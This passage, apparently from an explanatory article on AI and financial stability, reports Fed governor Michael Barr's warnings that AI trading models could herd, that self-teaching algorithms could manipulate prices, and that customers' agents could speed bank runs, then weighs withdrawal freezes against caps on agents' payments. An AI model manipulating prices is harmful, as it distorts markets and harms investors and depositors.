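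Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, also warned on 16 November that reliance on AI models in trading could lead to herding that disrupts markets, and that algorithms which teach themselves could manipulate prices. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that he feared faster bank runs too, if customers' agents all move deposits within moments of bad news.

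A trading halt would do nothing about that. Stopping withdrawals is also much more harmful than stopping share trading, since people need their deposits to buy food and pay rent, and a freeze at one bank could frighten customers of other banks. For deposits, the caps on agents' payments that Bank Underground describes may be safer than a full stop, because they would slow the outflow while still letting customers pay their bills.
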